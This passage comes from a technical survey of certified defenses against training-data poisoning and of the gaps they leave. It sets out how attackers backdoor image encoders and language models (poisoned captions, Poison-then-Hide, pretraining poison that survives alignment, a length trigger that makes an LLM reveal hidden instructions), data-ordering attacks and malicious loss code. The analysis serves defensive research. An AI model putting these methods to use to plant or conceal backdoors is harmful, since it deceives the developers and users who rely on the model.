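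The defender has to trust a different source of features in each task. For film reviews, Rosenfeld and colleagues took word features from a model pretrained on Google News. To tell dogs from fish, they trained a network on ImageNet without the dog and fish pictures. For CIFAR-10, they learned features from unlabeled images.

They also describe their method as a certified defense against altered images with correct labels, arguing that changing an image until its features no longer match its label is equivalent to changing the label. But the theorem compares two sets of labels for the same X. Altering an image changes X, which affects the weight of every label, so the theorem alone does not support this claim.

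For their label-flip variant, Levine and Feizi explicitly assume that the unlabeled data is "trustworthy". Altering one image could undermine the certificate.

The first concerns the partitions, because the defender deals out the images in sorted order. Suppose an attacker changes the first few pixels of the first image so that it moves to the middle of the order. In a set of 50,000, about 25,000 images each move up one place and into a neighboring partition. Every partition exchanges about half of its images for others, so all 50 base models learn from different labels than before.

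Hashing the images instead of sorting them prevents this, but it does not protect the features, which one network learns from all the images. One altered image among 50,000 can change that network's weights, and so the input to every base model. The effect of one image is probably small in practice, but an attacker who can alter one can often alter more. According to *The Platonic Defense* (2026), at least two earlier groups planted backdoors in image encoders, the networks that turn pictures into features, by poisoning only unlabeled data.

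### Poisoning the pretraining data

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis poisoned models of the same type as OpenAI's CLIP. Such a model has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on captioned pictures from the web so that a picture and its caption get similar features. A user can classify a photo without any labeled examples by checking whether its features are closer to those of "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a dog".

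In the targeted attack, the attacker picks one image and adds copies of it to the training data with captions that describe something else. The captions have to vary because, with only one, the model could satisfy the training objective by changing the caption's features instead of the image's. Changing the image's features is easier when there are many different captions.

When three of the 3 million pairs were poisoned, the model gave the image the attacker's label, one of 1,000 possible, in 40% of the trials. In the backdoor version, the attacker puts the same small patch on many different images. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the patch worked about half the time. An attacker could control the same share of LAION-400M by buying expired domains for $60 a year.

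When Carlini and Terzis trained a linear classifier on the encoder's features, a backdoor that fooled the model used directly sometimes did not affect the new classifier. The targeted attack worked in both uses or in neither. These results matter for certified defenses because several of them train a simple classifier on fixed features.

### Editing the weights

An attacker who distributes the model does not need to poison any data. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) retrains a clean encoder so that images with a trigger get features similar to those of a reference picture, such as a stop sign, while all other images keep roughly their old features. The attacker needs some unlabeled images and at least one picture of the target class, but not the victim's data.

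When the victim trained a traffic sign classifier on the backdoored encoder's features, the trigger worked 99% of the time. In most tests, accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most one percentage point. The attack also worked on Google's ImageNet encoder and on CLIP. Two detectors missed the backdoored classifiers, and PatchGuard, a provable defense against patches on images, gave only weak guarantees.

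The victim in those tests left the encoder unchanged. Many developers instead fine-tune the whole model, meaning that they continue training it on their own data, which can erase a backdoor. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, designed an attack for this case:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the victim's, simulates the fine-tuning several times, and designs a faint trigger that works on the simulated models but not on the original.
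2. The attacker trains the encoder to do the real task and to respond to the trigger.
3. The attacker trains it again to suppress the response, then publishes it.

With a common image classifier and aerial photos, the trigger worked 99.5% of the time after the second step and 0.01% of the time after the third. When the victim fine-tuned the model on clean data, the rate rose back to 87%. Two standard detectors found nothing in any of the five published encoders they were tested on.

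The attacker has to guess the victim's task. When the attacker prepared for photos of house numbers and the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the trigger almost never worked. CLIP-Inspector, a specialized tool, flagged all five backdoored CLIP models and cut the attack's success rate to about 2%. For other types of model, the researchers found no defense that reliably removed the backdoor without greatly reducing accuracy.

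### Does the backdoor survive in language models and robots?

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested four attacks that poisoned 0.1% of a language model's pretraining text. Three survived the training that turns the raw model into a chatbot, but the fourth, meant to unlock harmful answers, did not. One of the three, which makes the model useless when a trigger appears, survived even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned.

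Souly and colleagues found that simulated alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, reduced a backdoor's success rate to almost 0% in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 alignment examples weakened the backdoor considerably but did not remove it.

A backdoor is more likely to survive later training if the attacker plans for it. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) attacks models that control robots from camera images and instructions. The attacker finds the parts of the network that fine-tuning changes least and puts the backdoor only there. After fine-tuning on clean data, this attack worked in 79.8% of real-world robot tasks, compared with 36.6% for an earlier attack on such models. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as a trigger to make a language model reveal its hidden instructions. After fine-tuning on an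 unrelated task, the attack still worked about 40% of the time, and the model's accuracy on that task was normal.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) compares many backdoors and finds that later fine-tuning can erase, weaken or reroute them, or leave them intact. The table lists the cases with a reported success rate.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the victim does next | Success |
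|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis, one chosen image | 3 of 3 million image-caption pairs | Uses the model directly | 40% |
| Carlini and Terzis, any image with a patch | 300 of 3 million pairs | Uses the model directly | about 50% |
| Jia and colleagues, *BadEncoder* | The encoder's weights | Trains a traffic sign classifier on fixed features | 99% |
| Jin and colleagues | The encoder's weights | Fine-tunes everything on aerial photos | 87% |
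| *Inject Once Survive Later* | Selected parts of a robot model | Fine-tunes on clean data | 79.8% to 95.3% |
| *MetaBackdoor* | A language model, through fine-tuning | Fine-tunes on an unrelated task | about 40% |

None of these researchers attacked a certified ensemble. In ensembles that use fixed features, the victim never retrains the encoder, so the closest result is the 99% for *BadEncoder*. A backdoor like that of Jin and colleagues would probably stay dormant in such a system, because it needs fine-tuning to activate it.

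### Certificates built on foundation models

Foundation models are large pretrained models that developers use for many purposes. Researchers have certified several kinds of system built on them, but each certificate covers only the data that the developer adds and assumes that the foundation model can be trusted.

In few-shot classification, the user supplies a handful of labeled examples per class, and the foundation model computes the features. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) measures the distance between the features of the input and those of each example. For each class, it discards an equal number of the largest and smallest distances and averages the rest. It then predicts the class with the smallest average.

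Suppose each class has five photos, and FCert discards the two smallest and two largest distances in each class, leaving the middle one. If the distances to the cats are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and those to the dogs are 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, FCert predicts "cat" because 4 is less than 9. An attacker who replaces two photos in each class can at most raise the middle cat distance to 6 and lower the middle dog distance to 7, so the prediction is certified against two poisoned photos per class. An attacker who replaces three of the five photos in a class controls that class's middle distance.

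FCert assumes an attacker who knows every parameter of the foundation model but cannot change any. If a poisoned encoder places a cat photo with a sticker among the dogs, FCert's usual calculation certifies the label "dog". The researchers tested FCert with CLIP and with text models from Google and OpenAI that were available only through an online service, so users could not inspect the text models' weights. They acknowledge that an attacker may be unable to poison a few examples from a trusted source. Five photos per class are also much easier to check than the 400 million image-caption pairs used to train CLIP, although the researchers note that people have trouble spotting a subtly altered photo with a correct label.

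In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system retrieves passages from a document collection and a language model uses them to write an answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) presents a defense that splits the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group, and combines the answers so that a few bad passages cannot dominate. For some questions, this defense provably keeps answer quality above a minimum when an attacker injects a limited number of passages.

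A backdoor in either the search model or the language model could defeat this defense. A poisoned search model could fill the results with the attacker's passages, exceeding the limit. A poisoned language model could give the attacker's answer for every group, even if all the passages are clean. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a later method with provable guarantees, uses one pretrained model to find eight passages, another to turn text into numerical representations when the language model does not expose its own, and a third to write the answer. Its default test poisons one of the eight passages and none of the models.

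*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* describes an assistant that has to choose the right software tool for a request. The researchers split 50,000 training examples into 500 partitions and fine-tuned a copy of the same one-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, on each. The median certificate covered 249 changes, one fewer than the maximum for 500 models. They also certified the later stage in which models learn from human preferences. Every model in an ensemble again starts from the same pretrained model, and they limit the guarantee to manipulation of the preference data. They list backdoors with triggers as an open problem.

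Voting helped against poison in the preference data. In one test, an attack that altered 10% of that data succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.73% of the time against a vote of 20 models. Each of the 20 learned from a different part of the data, but they all started from the same pretrained model, so this result is no reason to expect similar protection against poison in that model.

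This method certifies against particular harmful outputs, which gives the defender some protection against a false sense of security. If a backdoor in the starting model already makes most of the ensemble choose a harmful output that the defender has listed, the radius for that output is 0, so the defender can see that something is wrong. A harmful output missing from the list would not trigger this warning.

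| Certificate | Data it covers | What it leaves trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Training labels | Images or text, and the feature extractor |
| Levine and Feizi, label-flip variant | Training labels | All images, and the features learned from them |
| Wang and colleagues, *FCert* | A few labeled examples per class | The foundation model |
| Xiang and colleagues | Retrieved passages | The search model and the language model |
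| *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* | Fine-tuning or preference examples | The pretrained language model |

### Pretraining inside each partition

The most direct repair is to split the pretraining data by hash as well, and train each base model only on its own part of both datasets. One change to either dataset then affects one vote, so a radius of 9 covers nine insertions or deletions in total across the two.

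Training a separate encoder on each partition loses most of the benefit of pretraining. On CIFAR-10, sharing features across partitions raised the accuracy of Levine and Feizi's vote by about 20 percentage points with 50 partitions and doubled it with 1,000. Splitting CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs 50 ways would leave 8 million for each encoder and require training 50 encoders.

The certificate would also cover only nine poisoned pairs out of 400 million. If three poisoned pairs gave an attacker a 40% chance of controlling an encoder's vote on one image, as in the 3-million-pair experiment, about 75 pairs spread over 25 encoders would switch ten votes on average, which is enough to overturn the 30–12–8 vote.

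### Using several encoders

A cheaper arrangement divides the base models among encoders from different suppliers. If each encoder serves v base models, an attacker who poisons e encoders and makes m changes to the labeled dataset can affect at most ev + m votes. The prediction is safe if

ev + m ≤ r.

If 50 base models shared five encoders equally, one poisoned encoder could corrupt ten votes, which exceeds a certified radius of 9. With ten encoders, it could corrupt only five, so the same radius would cover one poisoned encoder and four changes to the dataset. This follows from the voting proof, but nobody seems to have published a test of it. Accuracy would depend on finding ten good encoders, since a weak one would make its five models less reliable on every input.

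The formula counts poisoned encoders, so it helps only if poisoning one does not poison the others. Two companies that train on the same list of web images may download the same poisoned files. Or one company may have fine-tuned the other's model. A defender therefore needs to know where each encoder's weights and training data came from.

### Provenance and inspection

Documenting where a model came from stops some attackers. In *BadEncoder*, Jia and colleagues consider two attackers, a dishonest company that publishes its own backdoored encoder and an outsider who downloads a clean encoder, plants a backdoor and republishes it. If the original company signs its models digitally, users can detect the outsider's copy because it lacks a valid signature. But a dishonest company can sign its own backdoored model, and an honest one can unknowingly sign a model that it trained on poisoned web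 pages.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, has introduced model signing and automated scanning, but that few publishers have adopted them and that platforms have no common standard for checking a model's integrity. Safer file formats stop a model file from running hidden code on the user's computer, but they do not change what the model has learned.

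Defenders can also inspect or repair the encoder. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) considers the case where both the encoder and the developer's own dataset may contain backdoors, and tests a defense against five attacks on encoders and seven on datasets. Success in these tests is evidence about those twelve attacks, but it would not extend a certificate for the labeled data to the encoder.

### When the narrower guarantee is worth having

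Defenses for language models can rarely give up shared features. Each of the 500 tool-choosing models learned from 100 examples, far too few to train a language model from scratch. With the pretrained model, the vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. A faster version that fine-tuned only the last three layers reached 54%, and its median radius fell from 249 to 163.

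The narrower certificate is useful if it covers the data an attacker can most easily reach. A hospital might train its own encoder on scans from its own machines and pay outside workers to label the scans. A label-flip certificate would fit that situation well. On CIFAR-10, a defender who trusts the images can gain 20 points of accuracy.

A company might download a public encoder and label a few hundred photos in its own office. An outsider would have trouble changing any of those photos, but a patient one might get 300 captioned images into a web crawl used to train such encoders. A certificate for the photos would protect the part of the system that is already hardest to attack.

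## What can an attacker do to inputs the certificate does not cover?

Even if the training data and the pretrained model are clean, a certificate protects some inputs much better than others because each input has its own radius. Certified accuracy gives only the share of test inputs that are classified correctly with a radius that meets a chosen budget. An attacker who can choose the input will pick one with a small radius.

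### Picking the weakest input

The five test inputs in the earlier example had radii of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14, so their certified accuracy at a budget of 5 is 60%. An attacker with five changes would target the two uncertified inputs. The proof does not rule out that one change flips the input with radius 0 and three changes flip the one with radius 2.

The median certified radius does not show how weak the weakest inputs are. Radii of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5 have a median of 5, and so do radii of 0, 0, 5, 200 and 200. An attacker who can make one change to the training data cannot flip any prediction in the first case but may be able to flip two in the second.

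Levine and Feizi summarize their results with medians, such as nine changes for CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions. With that setup, the classifier was right on about 70% of the images, but Wang and colleagues could certify only about 46% of all the images against 10 changes. About a third of the images the classifier gets right therefore have no guarantee against an attack one change larger than the median radius.

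An attacker who has the training data can find these images easily. Partition aggregation is deterministic, so the attacker can train the same 50 models and compute the radius of any input they might use.

Attackers can often create new inputs too. Suppose 40% of programs have a certified radius below 5, and a malware author writes ten versions of a program. If the versions were independent, the chance that at least one has a radius below 5 would be 1 − 0.6^10, or 99.4%. The real chance is probably lower because versions of the same program resemble each other, but the author can keep writing more.

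Radii may also differ between groups of inputs. If 950 of 1,000 test emails are in English and 50 are in Welsh, certified accuracy can be 95% even though no Welsh email has a certificate. This could happen because each base model sees few examples of a rare group, so the models disagree about it more often. In the traffic sign dataset with 50 partitions, each model gets about 18 images of an average class but would get only two from a class of 100.

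Some evidence suggests that vulnerability to poisoning varies within a dataset. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, attacked linear classifiers that tell two handwritten digits apart. With 3% poison, the best attack raised the error by 2.7 percentage points for sixes versus nines and by 6.6 points for fours versus nines, which look more alike. These classifiers had no defense, so certified radii may not follow the same pattern.

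### One poisoned dataset has to do all the damage

Counting every uncertified input as lost is the opposite mistake, because the same changes have to defeat all the inputs together.

Suppose five base models choose between two labels for three inputs, and every vote is 3 to 2.

| Input | Models that vote for the winning label |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 |
| C | 1, 2, 4 |

Each input has a radius of 0, because an attacker can flip its prediction by capturing any one of the three models that vote for the winning label. Certified accuracy at a budget of one change is therefore 0%. But no model votes for the winning label on all three inputs, so an attack with one change leaves at least one prediction unchanged, although the defender cannot know which. For example, capturing model 1 flips A and C but not B.

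Chen and colleagues certify a whole collection of inputs together. They give each base model a variable that is 1 if the attacker captures it and 0 otherwise, limit the number of captured models to the attacker's budget, and use a solver to find the choice that changes the most predictions. The number of predictions left unchanged in that worst case is the minimum that will survive any attack within the budget. They still assume that the attacker fully controls a captured model's vote on every input.

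Finding the exact answer is computationally hard in general. The solver found it within about 100 seconds for two datasets with two classes each. For image datasets with ten classes, the researchers split the test set into small groups, let the attacker use the full budget against each group separately, and added up the damage. This gives a valid but looser guarantee. Groups of one image give the ordinary certified accuracy, and very large groups take too long to solve.

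The table gives their results for hash bagging on CIFAR-10 with 100 models. The last column is the reduction in the number of correct predictions that the attacker might be able to change.

| Insertions or deletions | Certified accuracy, one image at a time | Certified accuracy, images in groups | Reduction in possible losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53.96% | 55.70% | 20.3% |
| 10 | 45.71% | 48.41% | 16.0% |
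| 15 | 37.87% | 40.98% | 12.6% |
| 20 | 30.08% | 33.38% | 10.2% |
| 25 | 23.15% | 26.35% | 8.1% |

Accuracy improves by only two or three percentage points. The reduction in possible losses shrinks as the attacker's budget grows, because an attacker who can make more changes is more likely to find a combination that breaks most of the vulnerable predictions at once. The largest reduction was with 20 models on a dataset of electricity prices, where the number of predictions an attacker could alter with one change fell from 142 to 85 out of 10,000.

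Counting every input as lost is sometimes correct, because an attacker who captures more than half of the models controls every prediction. Chen and colleagues show this weakness in ordinary bagging with a fixed set of random subsamples. With 50 subsamples of 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, an image appears in one subsample on average, but a few appear in six or more, so an attacker may need only about five well-chosen images to reach over half of the models. At a budget of 5, ordinary bagging certified nothing, while hash bagging still certified most of the images.

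Chen and colleagues consider an attack on many predictions more harmful than an attack on one. But the collective figure is little help against a targeted attacker, where the relevant number is still the radius of the chosen input.

### Attacks on overall accuracy

The lethal dose conjecture, which concerns the prediction for one known input, has a similar limitation. Suya and colleagues point out that it can greatly overestimate the power of an attacker who can only insert examples and wants to lower overall accuracy.

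In their experiments, this kind of damage depended heavily on the data. With 3% poison and no defense, the error of a linear spam filter trained on the Enron emails rose from 2.9% to 34.8%, but the error on handwritten ones and sevens rose only from 1.2% to 3.6%. Low error on clean data does not show that a classifier is safe. When the researchers removed the 3% of emails closest to the classifier's boundary, the error without poison fell to 0.2%, but the attack still raised it by 33.1 percentage points.

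They explain the differences with three quantities, all measured along the direction that the classifier uses to separate the classes: the distance between the class averages, the spread within each class, and the range in which the attacker may place poisons. Tasks with well-separated classes, little spread and a small range are harder to poison. The distance between the averages was 6.25 times the spread for ones and sevens, but only 1.18 times the spread for the emails.

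The best attack is known exactly for a simplified problem with one feature and two bell-shaped classes of equal size. The attacker puts all the poison at the two ends of the allowed range, with the wrong label at each end. If there is enough poison and the range is wide enough, the classifier learns to give each class the other's label. With class centers four standard deviations apart, this would raise the error from 2.3% to 97.7%. Otherwise, the attack can only shift the boundary between the classes, which does much less damage.

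The paper shows that on real datasets, the three quantities correlate with the damage from known attacks. It also proves an upper bound on the damage, of the same type as the one for outlier filters.

### Making the system refuse to answer

A defender could reject every prediction whose radius is below some threshold. This makes it harder for an attacker to get a wrong answer accepted, but the attacker could instead try to push a correct answer's radius below the threshold.

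Suppose a system rejects predictions with a radius below 5. The vote of 30 for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 8 for "fox" has a radius of 9, so the system accepts it. An attacker who switches five votes from "cat" to "dog" makes the vote 25–17–8. The radius is now 4, so the system rejects the prediction. The attacker would need to switch ten votes to make "dog" win.

Each change lowers the radius by at most 1, so a system with threshold t keeps accepting a prediction with radius r after up to r − t changes. One more change may force a rejection. The table shows how the choice of threshold affects an attacker in this example.

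| Threshold | Changes that can force a rejection | Changes that can get "dog" accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rejections) | – | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 8 | 2 | 18 |
| 9 | 1 | 19 |

Each time the threshold rises by one, an attacker needs one more change to cause a wrong answer and one fewer to cause a rejection. It is easiest to force a rejection on inputs just above the threshold. Among the five test inputs, the one with radius 5 counts as certified at a budget of 5, but a single change might get it rejected.

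Whether a rejection helps the attacker depends on what the system does next. If a malware detector lets rejected programs run, the attacker needs only five changes instead of ten. If it blocks them, the attacker can use the same five changes to stop a competitor's harmless program. If it sends them to a person, the attacker can cause more rejections than reviewers can handle. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) acknowledges that attackers might try to make its certified defense abstain, and recommends a fallback method or human review.

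### Adding a trigger to the input

The voting theorem covers one input at a time, so the radius of a clean photo gives no guarantee for the same photo with a backdoor trigger, such as a sticker.

Suppose the 50 models, trained on clean data, vote 30–12–8 for "cat" on a photo, with "dog" second. A sticker covering the cat's ears changes the vote to 24–18–8. The radius falls from 9 to 3, so four poisons may be enough to make "dog" win on the photo with the sticker. Certified accuracy measured on clean photos would not reflect this drop.

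The defender can compute a radius for the photo with the sticker, but this guarantees only that training on clean data would have produced the same answer. If the sticker fools the models even without poisoning, the theorem certifies the wrong answer. This is why Wang and Feizi had to assume that the trigger would fail against a model trained without poisons.

### Certifying the data and the input together

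PECAN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, removes that assumption by combining partition aggregation with a certificate for changes to the input. The defender sets a limit on the trigger, such as three changed features, and then follows these steps:

1. Train the base models as in partition aggregation.
2. For each base model, try to prove that no trigger within the limit can change its prediction for this input. If the proof fails, the model abstains.
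3. Count the provable votes for the winning label (N₁), the provable votes for its rival (N₂) and the abstentions (N₃).

The certified radius is

r = ⌊ (N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2 ⌋

where t is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 otherwise. After r changes to the training set, the winner still has at least N₁ − r votes. The rival can have at most N₂ + N₃ + r, because the trigger might turn every abstaining model's vote to the rival. If the number before halving is negative, there is no certificate even for clean training data.

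Suppose that in the vote of 30 for "cat" and 12 for "dog", 26 of the "cat" votes and 10 of the "dog" votes are provable, and 8 of the 50 models abstain. The radius is then (26 − 10 − 8) / 2 = 4, compared with 9 for the photo without a trigger.

The formula needs a correction when there are more than two labels. Zhang and colleagues define the rival as the label with the second most votes overall, but another label may have more provable votes. Suppose 30 models vote "cat", 12 vote "dog" and 8 vote "fox", and only the "dog" votes are unprovable. With "dog" as the rival, the formula gives a radius of (30 − 0 − 12) / 2 = 9. But a trigger could turn the 12 "dog" votes to "fox", making the vote 30–20, and six captured models would then make it 24–26. The defender should compute the radius against every other label and use the smallest, which here is 5.

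#### Results on malware

The main test used a dataset with two labels, malware and harmless software, so this problem does not arise. The dataset has 600,000 training programs, each described by 2,351 features. The attacker altered harmless programs making up 0.1% of the training set so that the model would learn to treat certain feature values as signs of harmless software. The attacker then gave malware the same values, changing at most three features.

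The table shows what happened to malware with the trigger and to ordinary test programs. PECAN and the plain vote both used 3,000 partitions.

| Defense | Triggered malware missed | Triggered malware rejected | Ordinary programs labeled correctly | Ordinary programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.16% | – | 98.37% | – |
| Partition aggregation alone | 33.91% | 24.20% | 79.06% | 5.20% |
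| Input certificate alone | 6.64% | 64.49% | 62.04% | 32.27% |
| PECAN | 2.19% | 68.35% | 42.44% | 56.42% |
| PECAN without rejections | 25.47% | – | 89.15% | – |
| Feature Partition Aggregation | 0.72% | 65.00% | 76.41% | 23.38% |

Partition aggregation alone missed a third of the malware even though the attack was within its budget. The 600 altered programs count as 1,200 changes, and the missed third includes only predictions with a radius of at least 1,200. By the theorem, the same vote trained on clean data would have missed the same malware, so the three changed features were enough to cause these mistakes without the poison.

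PECAN missed far less malware, mostly because it rejected so many programs. A radius of 1,200 with 3,000 models requires about 2,700 provable votes for the same answer. Few programs reach that, and PECAN rejected more than half of the ordinary ones, so an attacker who wants rejections has little left to do. Using PECAN's uncertified answers in place of rejections brings the share of missed malware back up to 25.47%.

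Feature Partition Aggregation, an earlier certified defense, did better on this test because it divides features, rather than examples, among its models, so a trigger that always uses the same three features can affect at most three models. But the defense does not cover changed labels or inserted and deleted examples, and it rejected every image in a test with larger triggers.

In that image test, the attacker added a patch to 0.2% of the training images. On two classes of CIFAR-10, the patch fooled an undefended model 95.54% of the time and PECAN 0.87% of the time. PECAN rejected 77.27% of the images with the patch and 23.95% of the clean ones. On MNIST, the patch fooled PECAN 0.46% of the time, but the setting used there makes PECAN identical to partition aggregation, so that result is not evidence for the combined certificate.

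#### Limits of the combined certificate

The guarantee covers only triggers within the limit the defender chose. A certificate for three changed features gives no protection against a trigger that changes four, and raising the limit makes more models abstain.

PECAN is also hard to apply to large models because each proof about an input takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues report that one of the stronger proof methods would need 42 minutes to certify one small photo with 100 standard image classifiers.

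## What if the attacker controls the code, the data order or the settings?

PECAN and the other certificates described so far assume an honest training run. A trained model depends on more than its examples, though:

model = M(data, code, order, random numbers, settings).

A poisoning certificate limits what can happen when the data changes and the other four stay the same.

Several kinds of attacker can change the other four. Someone who slips a few lines of code into an open-source library reaches every developer who installs the new version. A company that trains models for hire controls the whole training run. An insider who cannot change the data may still be able to edit a configuration file.

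Suppose an insider edits the settings of a 50-model vote so that every base model trains on the whole dataset instead of its own partition. Accuracy rises because each model now sees 50 times as much data, and the models agree more often. The code that counts the votes still works as designed and reports a radius of 25 for a unanimous vote. But one poisoned image now reaches all 50 models, so the proof no longer covers even one change.

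### Changing only the order

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. The training code computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples, then moves the model's weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The method assumes that the batches are random samples of the data. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker who breaks this assumption can ruin a model without altering any examples.

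Say the code makes one pass over N batches with losses L₁ to L_N, starting from weights θ with a step size of η. The weights end up at approximately

θ − η Σ ∇L_j(θ) + η² Σ ∇²L_j(θ) ∇L_k(θ),

where the last sum runs over every pair in which batch k came before batch j. The first sum is the same in any order, but the last one is not, and the attacker exploits it over many passes.

Computing the worst order directly would be expensive, so the attacker uses a shortcut:

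1. During the first pass, record the examples and train a small substitute model on them.
2. Rank the examples by the substitute's loss.
3. From then on, feed the real model its examples in a harmful order, for instance from the easiest to the hardest.

This requires no access to the real model and no prior knowledge of the data. The table gives test accuracy under the most damaging of the four orders the researchers tried. AGNews is a collection of news articles, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

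| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.51% | 75.56% | 90.87% |
| Reorders whole batches | 78.18% | 51.48% | 90.35% |
| Moves examples between batches | 26.13% | 18.00% | 56.54% |

The bottom row understates the damage to the two image models, because their best results came from the first pass, while the attacker was still collecting data. Their accuracy then fell to about the level of random guessing. Reordering batches only during the tenth pass still left a CIFAR-10 model about 3 points less accurate at the hundredth.

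The attacker can also plant a backdoor. The attack code calculates how a batch of mislabeled images with a trigger would change the weights, draws 300 random batches of ordinary images, and trains the model on the batch that would change them most similarly. On CIFAR-10, a trigger that affected 30% of the image worked 91% of the time if the attacker could see the model and up to 68% if not, compared with more than 99% for ordinary poisoning. Another trigger of the same size, made of nine white lines, worked 34% of the time at best, and the rates varied widely between target classes. This attack does more than reorder the data, because some images repeat and others drop out.

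Counted in insertions and deletions to the stored dataset, all of these attacks have size zero.

### What sorting and fixed seeds can do

Partition aggregation sorts each partition and fixes the random seed, so shuffling the stored files has no effect. Whether this stops an order attack depends on which part of the system the attacker controls. Shumailov and colleagues list the operating system, the disk, the storage system, the code that samples batches and the code that loads them in advance. Sorting cannot undo changes made by the last two, which run after it. A compromised disk is also dangerous if the training code rereads the files on every pass, because the disk could return one image when the defender hashes the file and another during training. The defender can prevent this by loading each partition once and keeping it in memory.

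None of this stops a dishonest trainer, who can skip the sort. A trainer could also follow every step but choose seeds that change the result. In the vote of 30 for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 8 for "fox", ten models have to switch from "cat" to "dog". If retraining with a new seed switches a model one time in five, this takes about 50 extra runs, or 75 minutes on one graphics processor at the speed Levine and Feizi reported. Every model in the final ensemble would still come from a correct run on clean data. Levine and Feizi use the partition's number as the seed, which prevents this attack if someone checks that the trainer used those seeds.

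Ordinary hardware can break the proof without any attacker. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs. Over thousands of steps, the differences can grow until two runs produce models that give different outputs for a borderline input.

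Suppose a rerun has a 5% chance of changing each base model's vote on a photo, and an attacker makes five changes that alter five models' votes. The chance that the rerun changes the votes of five or more of the other 45 models is about 7%. That would make at least ten changed votes in total, more than a radius of 9 covers.

A weaker guarantee still holds if the rounding in one partition's run does not depend on the data in the other partitions. The proof still works for any fixed pattern of rounding, so the attacker cannot change the answer that this particular run would have given on clean data. The only difference is that the defender can no longer claim that a fresh run would give the same answer.

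### When someone tampers with bagging's random draws

Bagging's proof allows random training, but its certificate depends on the defender's random number generator drawing subsamples with the probabilities the proof assumes. With 50,000 images and subsamples of 1,000, one replaced image should appear in about 2% of the subsamples. An attacker who controls the generator can put that image into all of them, so one change can affect every vote.

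An attacker who can only predict the generator, for example because the developer left the seed at a well-known default, gains less. Generators typically pick positions in a list, and with 1,000 subsamples, the average position appears in about 20 of them and a few appear in about 40. An attacker who can put poisons in the most frequently picked positions roughly doubles the effect of each poison. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness when they attacked ordinary bagging with a fixed set of subsamples.

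A broken random number generator can also inflate the certified radius. If it produces the same subsample every time, the defender trains 1,000 near-copies of one model, which will usually vote unanimously. Because the statistical bounds assume independent draws, the defense then certifies the prediction against more than 30 replaced images, even though one poisoned image in that subsample might change every vote.

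Partition aggregation can therefore safely use a public, fixed seed, which is easy to check. In bagging, the defender should draw the seed after data collection ends, from a source the attacker cannot predict. Shumailov and colleagues argue more generally that developers should be able to show where the randomness that selects their batches came from.

### Malicious loss code

An attacker who can change the training code does not need to touch the dataset at all. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, changed only the code that computes the loss. The attacker never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. On each batch, the malicious code does the following:

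1. It computes the normal loss.
2. It copies some of the images, adds the trigger, gives the copies the attacker's label, and computes a second loss on them.
3. It returns a weighted sum of the two losses.

If the loss weights are wrong, the model fails to learn either its real task or the backdoor. The attacker cannot tune them in advance, so the code picks them during training. It finds the nonnegative weights α₁ and α₂ that add up to 1 and minimize ‖α₁g₁ + α₂g₂‖², where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two losses.

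On ImageNet, a classifier trained this way matched the 65.3% accuracy of a clean one and gave the attacker's label to 99% of images with a nine-pixel trigger. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model instead, a single-pixel trigger was enough. Another attack made a film review classifier label as positive 98% of reviews that mentioned the director Ed Wood, so the attacker did not have to alter the input.

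The 50 base models in a voting defense would normally all use the same loss code, so they would all learn the backdoor even though the data on disk stayed clean. A photo with the trigger could then get the wrong label with a certified radius of 25.

Limiting each example's influence does not help either. The researchers clipped the gradients and added noise, as in differentially private training, at a level that stopped an attack poisoning 1% of the data. The malicious code still reached 99%, because it adds the backdoor loss to every batch. A certificate that counts contributors would not cover it, for the same reason.

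Anyone can read the code, but perhaps few people do. The tests that came with three popular machine learning libraries checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. The attack also slows training and uses more memory, but a developer would notice only if they knew how long the run should take.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose recording the model's computational graph, the list of operations that produce the loss, and comparing it with a signed copy at every training step. The comparison can reveal an extra loss, which adds operations to the graph. This check assumes the attacker controls only the loss code and cannot alter the signed graph, so it would not catch a tampered seed or data order.

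### Backdoors that a dishonest trainer can hide

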